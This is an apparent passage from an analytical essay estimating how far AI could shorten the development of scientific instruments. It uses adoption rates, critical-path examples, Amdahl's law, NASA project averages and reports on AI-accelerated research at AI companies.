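The share of improvements that users develop depends on the kind of improvement. *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation* (Riggs and von Hippel, 1994) looked at 64 innovations in two techniques for analysing the chemistry of surfaces. Users tended to develop the scientifically important ones, such as a new kind of measurement, while manufacturers tended to develop the commercially important ones. This makes sense, since a scientist gains from a new measurement even if nobody else wants it, while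 a company needs customers.

Cryo-EM followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues used the new cameras, and their correction for moving particles made the cameras much more valuable. One of these users, Sjors Scheres, also wrote RELION, an analysis program that researchers used for almost 46% of the maps released in 2016. Meanwhile, academic laboratories in New York and Maastricht were developing robots to prepare samples.

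If one laboratory in 50 comes up with an important improvement each year, five laboratories will produce one every ten years on average, and 200 will produce four a year. Slow adoption therefore delays the next generation of instruments as well as the results from this one. Builders who do all their design work before anyone else has used the instrument will miss most of these ideas, even if AI makes that work very fast.

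### What AI can shorten

AI can already take over some of the operator's work. *AEcroscopyWave* (Liu, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for microscopes that scan a surface with a fine tip. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a language model writes the program to run it. Any new code the program needs must first run without errors on a virtual microscope, and then a person must approve it. The virtual microscope checks only whether the commands work, so the person still has to judge whether the experiment makes sense. With tools like this and common drivers such as Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a newcomer can spend less time learning each machine's software.

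AI can probably save the most labour in analysis. Turner and colleagues report that programmers have used the maps in the EMDB to train AI tools that find particles in noisy images, sharpen maps and build atomic models. AI could also write the missing manuals and answer beginners' questions at any hour. A realistic simulator might replace some of the 40 hours of practice, although people would still have to learn to handle fragile frozen samples.

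How much calendar time this saves depends on how a laboratory gets access. The table compares a laboratory that buys its own microscope with one that uses a national centre. The durations, in months, are invented but plausible.

| Step | Own microscope | Own microscope, with AI | National centre | National centre, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application and decision | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Delivery and building work | 9 | 9 | – | – |
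| Installation | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Training | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| First project | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 26 | 17 | 11 |

AI saves the laboratory with its own microscope eight months, or 24%. Using a national centre instead saves 17 months without any AI. AI then cuts the time at the centre by a further 35%, a larger share because there is less waiting left. However, the centre has a fixed number of microscope hours, so if AI lets many more groups apply, the waiting list will grow unless somebody pays for more microscopes.

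Medical instruments also need approval from regulators. A laboratory at EPFL worked on a retinal implant from 2015, and the implant needed several years of prototypes and animal tests before it was ready for trials in people. In Switzerland, the first trial of a new device usually involves one to five patients at one hospital, and later trials involve several dozen patients at more hospitals. AI could prepare the documents for regulators, but doctors would still have to wait to see how the patients did.

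Replication requires laboratory work as well as analysis. Since February 2022, the EMDB has required researchers to submit two separate maps, each made from half of their data, for most types of cryo-EM work. Software can compare these maps to check the claimed resolution within minutes. But another laboratory has to make and measure its own sample to find out whether the original was unusual.

### Is adoption optional?

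A great discovery can come from a single instrument. Around 1930, Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason used a spectrograph on Mount Wilson to show that the Universe is expanding. Fabricant considers the spectrograph's frame a textbook example of bad design, because the four parallel tubes that held the optics had no diagonal bracing. Nobody needed to copy the spectrograph for the discovery to count. If a few experts, or an AI system, can get the result from the first working instrument, it may seem wrong to count the years of adoption as development time.

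This argument is convincing for telescopes, particle colliders and gravitational-wave detectors. They observe things common to all scientists, so one dataset can serve everyone. Their users need processed data and an independent check more than a machine of their own.

The argument is weaker when each laboratory has its own samples. The Protein Data Bank now has more than 245,000 structures, and Gauvin and colleagues note that they were fundamental to training AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold thus depended on thousands of researchers studying different molecules over several decades. A medical scanner or a DNA sequencer likewise has most of its effect through routine use.

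AI could make local ownership of instruments less important, though. In 2005 a chemist told the National Academies that travelling to a distant NMR spectrometer was a poor way to work, because a single project needed a dozen or more experiments. Today the chemist could post the sample once and let an AI agent run all the experiments. Outside users of Montana's microscope can already control data collection remotely. Posting samples won't work for living tissue or for samples that decay within hours. Having AI agents run the instruments could also leave fewer people who know them well enough to improve them, unless the agents start inventing improvements themselves.

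For a one-off instrument, development time can reasonably be measured up to the first outside result. For a laboratory instrument, it helps to also report the time until half of the laboratories that could use it do so. Going from 10% to 50% of those laboratories takes 2.2/*r* years. At *r* = 0.5 that is 4.4 years, longer than the average NASA instrument took from preliminary design to delivery.

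## Estimating how much AI would shorten a project

An estimate for a whole project has to combine the savings in design, fabrication, testing and calibration without counting the same month twice. It also has to allow for tasks that start to hold up the project once others are faster.

### The procedure

1. List the tasks on the critical path, and on any other path that is nearly as long.
2. Split each task's calendar time into labour-limited time *L* and process-limited time *P*.
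3. Replace *L* with *L*/*s*, where *s* is the speed-up factor for that work.
4. Reduce the number of build-test cycles if better design or diagnosis would prevent some of them.
5. Add up every path again and find the longest.
6. Repeat with different guesses to see which ones change the answer.

The value of *s* should cover the whole task, including the time people spend checking the AI's work. If AI does a 20-day analysis in one day and an engineer needs three days to check it, *s* is 5.

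As an example, a laboratory plans to build a cooled infrared camera. The durations, in months, are invented.

| Task | *L* | *P* | Now | With *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the optics and housing | 11 | 1 | 12 | 2.1 |
| Machining | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Specifying the detector | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Delivery of the detector | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Six build-test cycles | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.3 |

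Testing can start when both the machined parts and the detector are ready. The machined parts take 18 months and the detector 16, so the critical path runs through the optics and the project lasts 27 months. With AI, the machined parts are ready after 7.2 months, but the detector still takes 13.3, so the project lasts 19.6 months, a speed-up factor of 1.4. Someone who followed only the original critical path would predict 13.5 months and a factor of 2.

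If better design also prevents two of the six cycles, the total falls to 17.5 months. The team would then save the most time by changing the detector. A stock model that arrives in five months would put the optics back on the critical path and cut the total to 11.4 months, a factor of 2.4. Before AI, the same change would have saved nothing, because the detector had two months of slack.

### Amdahl's law

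When the critical path stays the same, a short formula gives the answer. Let a project take time *T*, and let *f* be the fraction of it that AI speeds up by a factor *s*. The rest takes as long as before, so the new duration is

*T*′ = (1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*.

Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the overall speed-up factor:

*S* = *T*/*T*′ = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is one over the share that AI doesn't speed up. This is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

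If AI speeds up tasks that take half of a project's time, the whole project can go at most 2 times as fast, even if those tasks become instant. The limit rises to 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so speeding up the last few tasks matters far more than speeding up the first few. Economists have found the same pattern in whole economies. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, cites work by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automating most of the steps in producing ideas has a very different effect from automating all of them.

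The limit also means that very fast AI may shorten a project only slightly more than fairly fast AI would. If *f* is one half, speeding up the accelerated work tenfold makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and speeding it up a hundredfold makes it 1.98 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a more general model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two correspond roughly to *f* and *s*. The third depends partly on whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, such as whether a thousand simulations can replace one test.

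### The NASA averages

According to figures that Bitten and Mahr reprint, NASA's instruments took an average of 42.6 months from the start of preliminary design to delivery, with 20.0 months before the critical design review (CDR) and 22.6 after it. A first approximation treats all the time before CDR as labour that AI can speed up and all the time after it as fixed.

| Assumption | Months before CDR | Months after CDR | Total | Speed-up factor |
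|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 20.0 | 22.6 | 42.6 | 1 |
| Ten times faster before CDR | 2.0 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 1.7 |
| Instant before CDR | 0 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 1.9 |
| Ten times faster before CDR, no overrun after it | 2.0 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 2.5 |
| Ten times faster overall | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10 |

Removing the 7.5-month overrun after CDR would shorten the project much more than going from a tenfold speedup in design to instant design. But better design would remove the whole overrun only if design errors caused all of it, and some of it surely came from late suppliers, shortages of money and workmanship errors. The saving from better design is therefore somewhere between 0 and 7.5 months.

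Shortening the project by a factor of ten would leave 4.3 months for all of it. If the work before CDR took 2.0 of those months, the later stages would also have to go ten times faster. Even if design took no time, fabrication and testing would have to go more than five times faster.

### Correcting the split

The first approximation is wrong in both directions. Teams test prototypes and wait for panels to meet before CDR, and after it they spend a good deal of time diagnosing faults and assembling hardware. Let *a* be the process-limited share of the time before CDR, *b* the labour-limited share of the time after it, and *D* the months after CDR. The new total is

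*T*′ = 20.0 × (*a* + (1 − *a*)/*s*) + *D* × ((1 − *b*) + *b*/*s*).

NASA's milestone dates aren't enough to determine *a* or *b*, so the next table uses three guesses, with *s* = 10. *D* is 22.6 with the overrun and 15.1 without it.

| Guess | *a* | *b* | Total with the overrun | Factor | Total without it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly physical | 50% | 10% | 31.6 | 1.3 | 24.7 | 1.7 |
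| Middle | 30% | 30% | 23.9 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| Mostly labour | 10% | 50% | 16.2 | 2.6 | 12.1 | 3.5 |

The two corrections roughly cancel in the middle row, so its result is close to the first approximation. The full range is 1.3 to 3.5, well below ten. Making the labour instant would raise the highest figure only to 4.5.

Changing one guess at a time shows which facts are worth finding out. In the middle row without the overrun, raising *s* from 10 to 100 saves less than two months. Removing the overrun saves five and a half months. A team that wanted a better forecast would therefore learn more by tracing the project's faults to their causes than by measuring exactly how fast its AI works.

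These totals stop at delivery. NASA missions in a similar sample averaged 64 months from preliminary design to launch, about 21 months more. If those extra months stayed the same, the 17.1-month instrument would launch after 38.5 months, and the factor would be 1.7 instead of 2.5. Finishing the instrument early doesn't remove this time. Bitten and Mahr describe two missions, QuikSCAT and QuikTOMS, whose instruments were largely finished before NASA acquired the spacecraft. Integration and launch still took two years, which is considered fast.

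The totals also leave out the concept work before preliminary design, and a large saving there would raise the factor.

### A comparison with AI research

AI companies offer a test of this reasoning because they use AI heavily in their own research, which doesn't require physical steps such as polishing mirrors or growing crystals. If Amdahl's law limits how much AI speeds up their work, it should limit instrument development more.

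Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model of that name, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. Amdahl's law shows how both findings can hold. If the automated components took up a fifth of the critical path between one model and the next, doing them instantly would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.25, which would be hard to see in a trend.

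The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more positive in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if AI is doing work that would otherwise have required more people, or if progress sped up after the October report. But the October finding deserves more weight than a general remark about causes, because it came from a formal assessment of the pace.

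Anthropic seems to have gained more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. According to METR's tentative findings, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

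Amdahl's law can also be used to infer the minimum share of the work that AI sped up from the overall speedup. If AI doubled the pace of a fixed set of tasks, the tasks it sped up must have taken at least half the original time, since 1/(1 − *f*) has to be at least 2, where *f* is their share of that time. A doubling is therefore a large change, even though it looks modest next to the speed at which AI writes code.

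METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that, on a simple extrapolation, fully self-improving AI could be less than a year away. The infrared camera gives some reason for caution, because its detector would not have looked like a bottleneck until the optics became faster.

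Other evidence suggests that AI cannot yet take over some tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the performance of coding agents in the company's own research as uneven. Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with an early "no", based on a new test called InnovationEval. The largest documented speedup in a field with no hardware to fabricate is about a factor of two, which is within the range calculated for NASA's instruments. The comparison is loose because the first figure measures the pace of a whole company and the second measures the length of a project.

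### Three cases

In the NASA table, all labour speeds up equally, but an AI system that runs only on computers can't do hands-on work such as tightening bolts. Separating that work from desk work gives three situations to compare. In the first, AI does the design, analysis and planning while people do the rest. In the second, robots also do much of the assembly and testing. In the third, suppliers have far more capacity because AI and robots have helped to build and run new factories.

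The table divides the 42.6 months by kind of time. It keeps the middle row's split between labour and process, but the finer division is invented.

| Kind of time (months) | Now | AI labour alone | With automated laboratories | With expanded manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 15.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hands-on work | 5.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Waiting for suppliers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
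| Tests and physical processes | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reviews, funding and permissions | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Total | 42.6 | 25.4 | 19.7 | 12.2 |
| Speed-up factor | 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

In the case with AI labour alone, desk work goes ten times faster, and better design prevents a quarter of the build-test cycles, which reduces hands-on work and testing by a quarter. This case is closest to what teams can do now, although nobody has yet shown a tenfold gain across the whole design of a complicated instrument.

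Automated laboratories make the hands-on work three times faster, about the speedup Carnegie Mellon's researchers got when running their experiments. They also halve the testing time by running overnight and testing several variants at once. Small bench instruments could benefit soon, but a three-tonne spectrograph would need cranes, as well as robots that can work inside a crowded vacuum vessel. Most observatories don't have such robots or the budget for them.

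Expanded manufacturing has the largest effect in this table because waiting for suppliers has become half of the remaining time. It is also the furthest in the future, and it helps only projects that start after the factories exist. If a new detector plant takes two years to build, it can't speed up an order that arrives in 18 months.

In the third case, reviews, funding and permissions take as long as before, but their share of the total rises from 9% to 31% because the rest of the project is shorter. Cutting them to one month would reduce the total to 9.4 months, a factor of 4.5. A tenfold reduction would also require halving the remaining time, including the time spent on physical tests.

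### The dispute over physical bottlenecks

People disagree about how much AI can shorten the slow steps in developing hardware. Few on either side expect it to have no effect or to make the process instant.

The argument for a firm limit on how much AI could shorten a project starts from the claim that physical steps have minimum durations. In a 2024 essay, Amodei made this claim about hardware and materials as well as cells and animals. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei partly agrees. He expects constraints that are hard in the short run to become easier to avoid later, as intelligence leads to new experimental methods.

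The minimum time depends on the method, so a designer can sometimes avoid it by choosing a different method, as with the infrared camera's stock detector. This works less well for the most advanced instruments, because the slow component is often what makes them better than their predecessors. Using stock detectors in Roman would have saved years but made its camera worse.

Better measuring tools may also relax the limit. Another commenter in the same discussion notes that Amodei credits such tools with cutting through complexity in biology, and asks why they shouldn't do the same in other fields. A sensor that could measure a mirror accurately while the polishing tool is running would remove many of the pauses in polishing, but developing that sensor would be an instrument project of its own.

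The second claim is that the steps must follow one another. Amodei argues that teams have to repeat experiments and hardware designs an "irreducible" number of times to learn what nobody can work out by logic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* answers that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful ones, analysing the results, and running more of them in parallel.

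A simple example shows when running tests in parallel works. Suppose one of an instrument's 1,024 parts is faulty, and a team can replace any group of parts and see whether the instrument then works. The team can find the fault in ten rounds by replacing half of the remaining suspects each time, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With ten copies of the instrument that share the fault, it can find the fault in one round. The team numbers the parts from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary, then replaces every part whose first digit is 1 in the first copy, every part whose second digit is 1 in the second copy, and so on. Each digit of the faulty part's number is 1 if the corresponding copy now works and 0 if it doesn't.

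Running ten tests at once instead of one after another saves nine rounds without any new physics, but it requires ten copies of the instrument. It also fails if a second fault shows up only after the team has repaired the first, because no choice of tests in the first round can reveal it. AI could help by predicting the second fault. So there is a minimum number of cycles, but it depends on how much the team can foresee, and nobody has measured how far AI reduces it.

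Some faults appear only in use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether the outside world limits the pace of AI because developers of products such as self-driving cars can learn from real failures only after they happen, and because people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Laboratory instruments are easier to test in use than cars, since a bad measurement rarely hurts anyone. Makers could send early versions to many willing laboratories at once, which they can't do with a space instrument.

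A third claim is that the supply of workshops, machines and skilled workers is more or less fixed. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) challenges this most directly, arguing that AI could make physical industry grow extremely fast. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) describes three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human labour, and finally manufacturers can place individual atoms.

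The first phase matters most for instruments in the near future, because it needs no new robots. An AI system could watch a technician through a camera and explain how the best technician in the world would do the job. David Manheim replies that Davidson and Hadshar probably underestimate the gain, because they assume that worker quality follows a bell curve, when the best workers may be many times better than the average. The Orbitrap's electrodes are weak evidence for his view, since one workshop made a good set and others failed for years. But the first set was made on a brand-new lathe, so good equipment or luck, as well as skill, may explain the difference.

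The later phases depend on robots. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate they would make about a million a year by the end of 2028, though growth from such a small base could slow long before then. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and powerful AI might run it faster. General-purpose robots would still have to learn to make parts that only a few specialists can make today.

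Institutions are a different kind of bottleneck because physics doesn't set their speed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. They say that AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore organisational and regulatory obstacles. This criticism only partly applies to Amodei's essay, which lists laws, habits and the behaviour of governments among the limiting factors.

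Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who name a bottleneck, such as the years that clinical trials take, without asking whether testing could be faster. The same question applies to instruments. A funding agency could accept proposals all year, and a review panel could approve subsystems as each becomes ready, as ESO did for MICADO. These changes need little or no AI, and the table of three cases suggests that they become more valuable as everything else gets faster.

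### A century of progress in a decade

The broader forecast is about the pace of whole fields, which can rise even if single projects stay slow. Ten teams working in parallel can produce ten instruments in the time one team needs for one. Amodei relies on this distinction when he predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He even leaves open the possibility of 1,000 years in that time, but is very sceptical of 100 years in one. A single year is too short for several rounds of hardware and animal experiments, however many teams run them.

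Whether a century's progress in instruments could fit into a decade depends on how much of it had to happen in sequence. At 42.6 months each, about 28 projects fit end to end into a century. A decade has room for seven projects of 17.1 months, or nearly ten of 12.2 months. If each project depended on the one before it, neither pace would fit all 28 into a decade. Amodei thinks that many and perhaps most of the major discoveries in biology are independent, so the longest chain of dependent projects may be much shorter than 28.

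MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on a model in which each advance requires more research effort than the last, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the results. They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for physical experiments and equipment, which gives a requirement of 10,000-fold growth. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, a thousand times the requirement.

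Under Amdahl's law, that margin, however large, would not shorten a project's process-limited time. A mirror that takes three months to anneal takes three months whether AI does ten thousand or ten million times as much thinking. The allowance of a factor of ten therefore assumes that thinking can replace a lot of physical work, which is the point in dispute.

The speedup depends heavily on how much process-limited time extra thinking could save, as a rough calculation shows. The middle row of the NASA estimate has about 21.8 months of process-limited time. If every tenfold increase in thinking let teams avoid 20% of the remaining time, by choosing better methods or preventing tests, a ten-million-fold increase would leave 0.8⁷ × 21.8 = 4.6 months. If labour were also instant, the project would be about nine times faster. If each tenfold increase saved only 5%, 15.2 months would remain and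 the project would be 2.8 times faster. Neither percentage comes from data, but whether instruments could keep up with a century of progress in a decade depends largely on which is closer to the truth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth even if particle physics stood still for lack of new instruments. This is a reasonable defence of the general forecast, but fields waiting for new hardware might still lag far behind. Those fields could gain from theory and from reanalysing old data until they reached questions that only a new instrument could answer.

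Timing also matters, because a team can avoid slow components only while the design is open. In *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics*, Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2026) want to test AI at facilities now under construction, and hope that later experiments, such as the proposed FCC-ee collider at CERN, can be built around it from the start. Among the largest instruments, the projects that could benefit most from AI have therefore not yet reached the stages where most delays occur.
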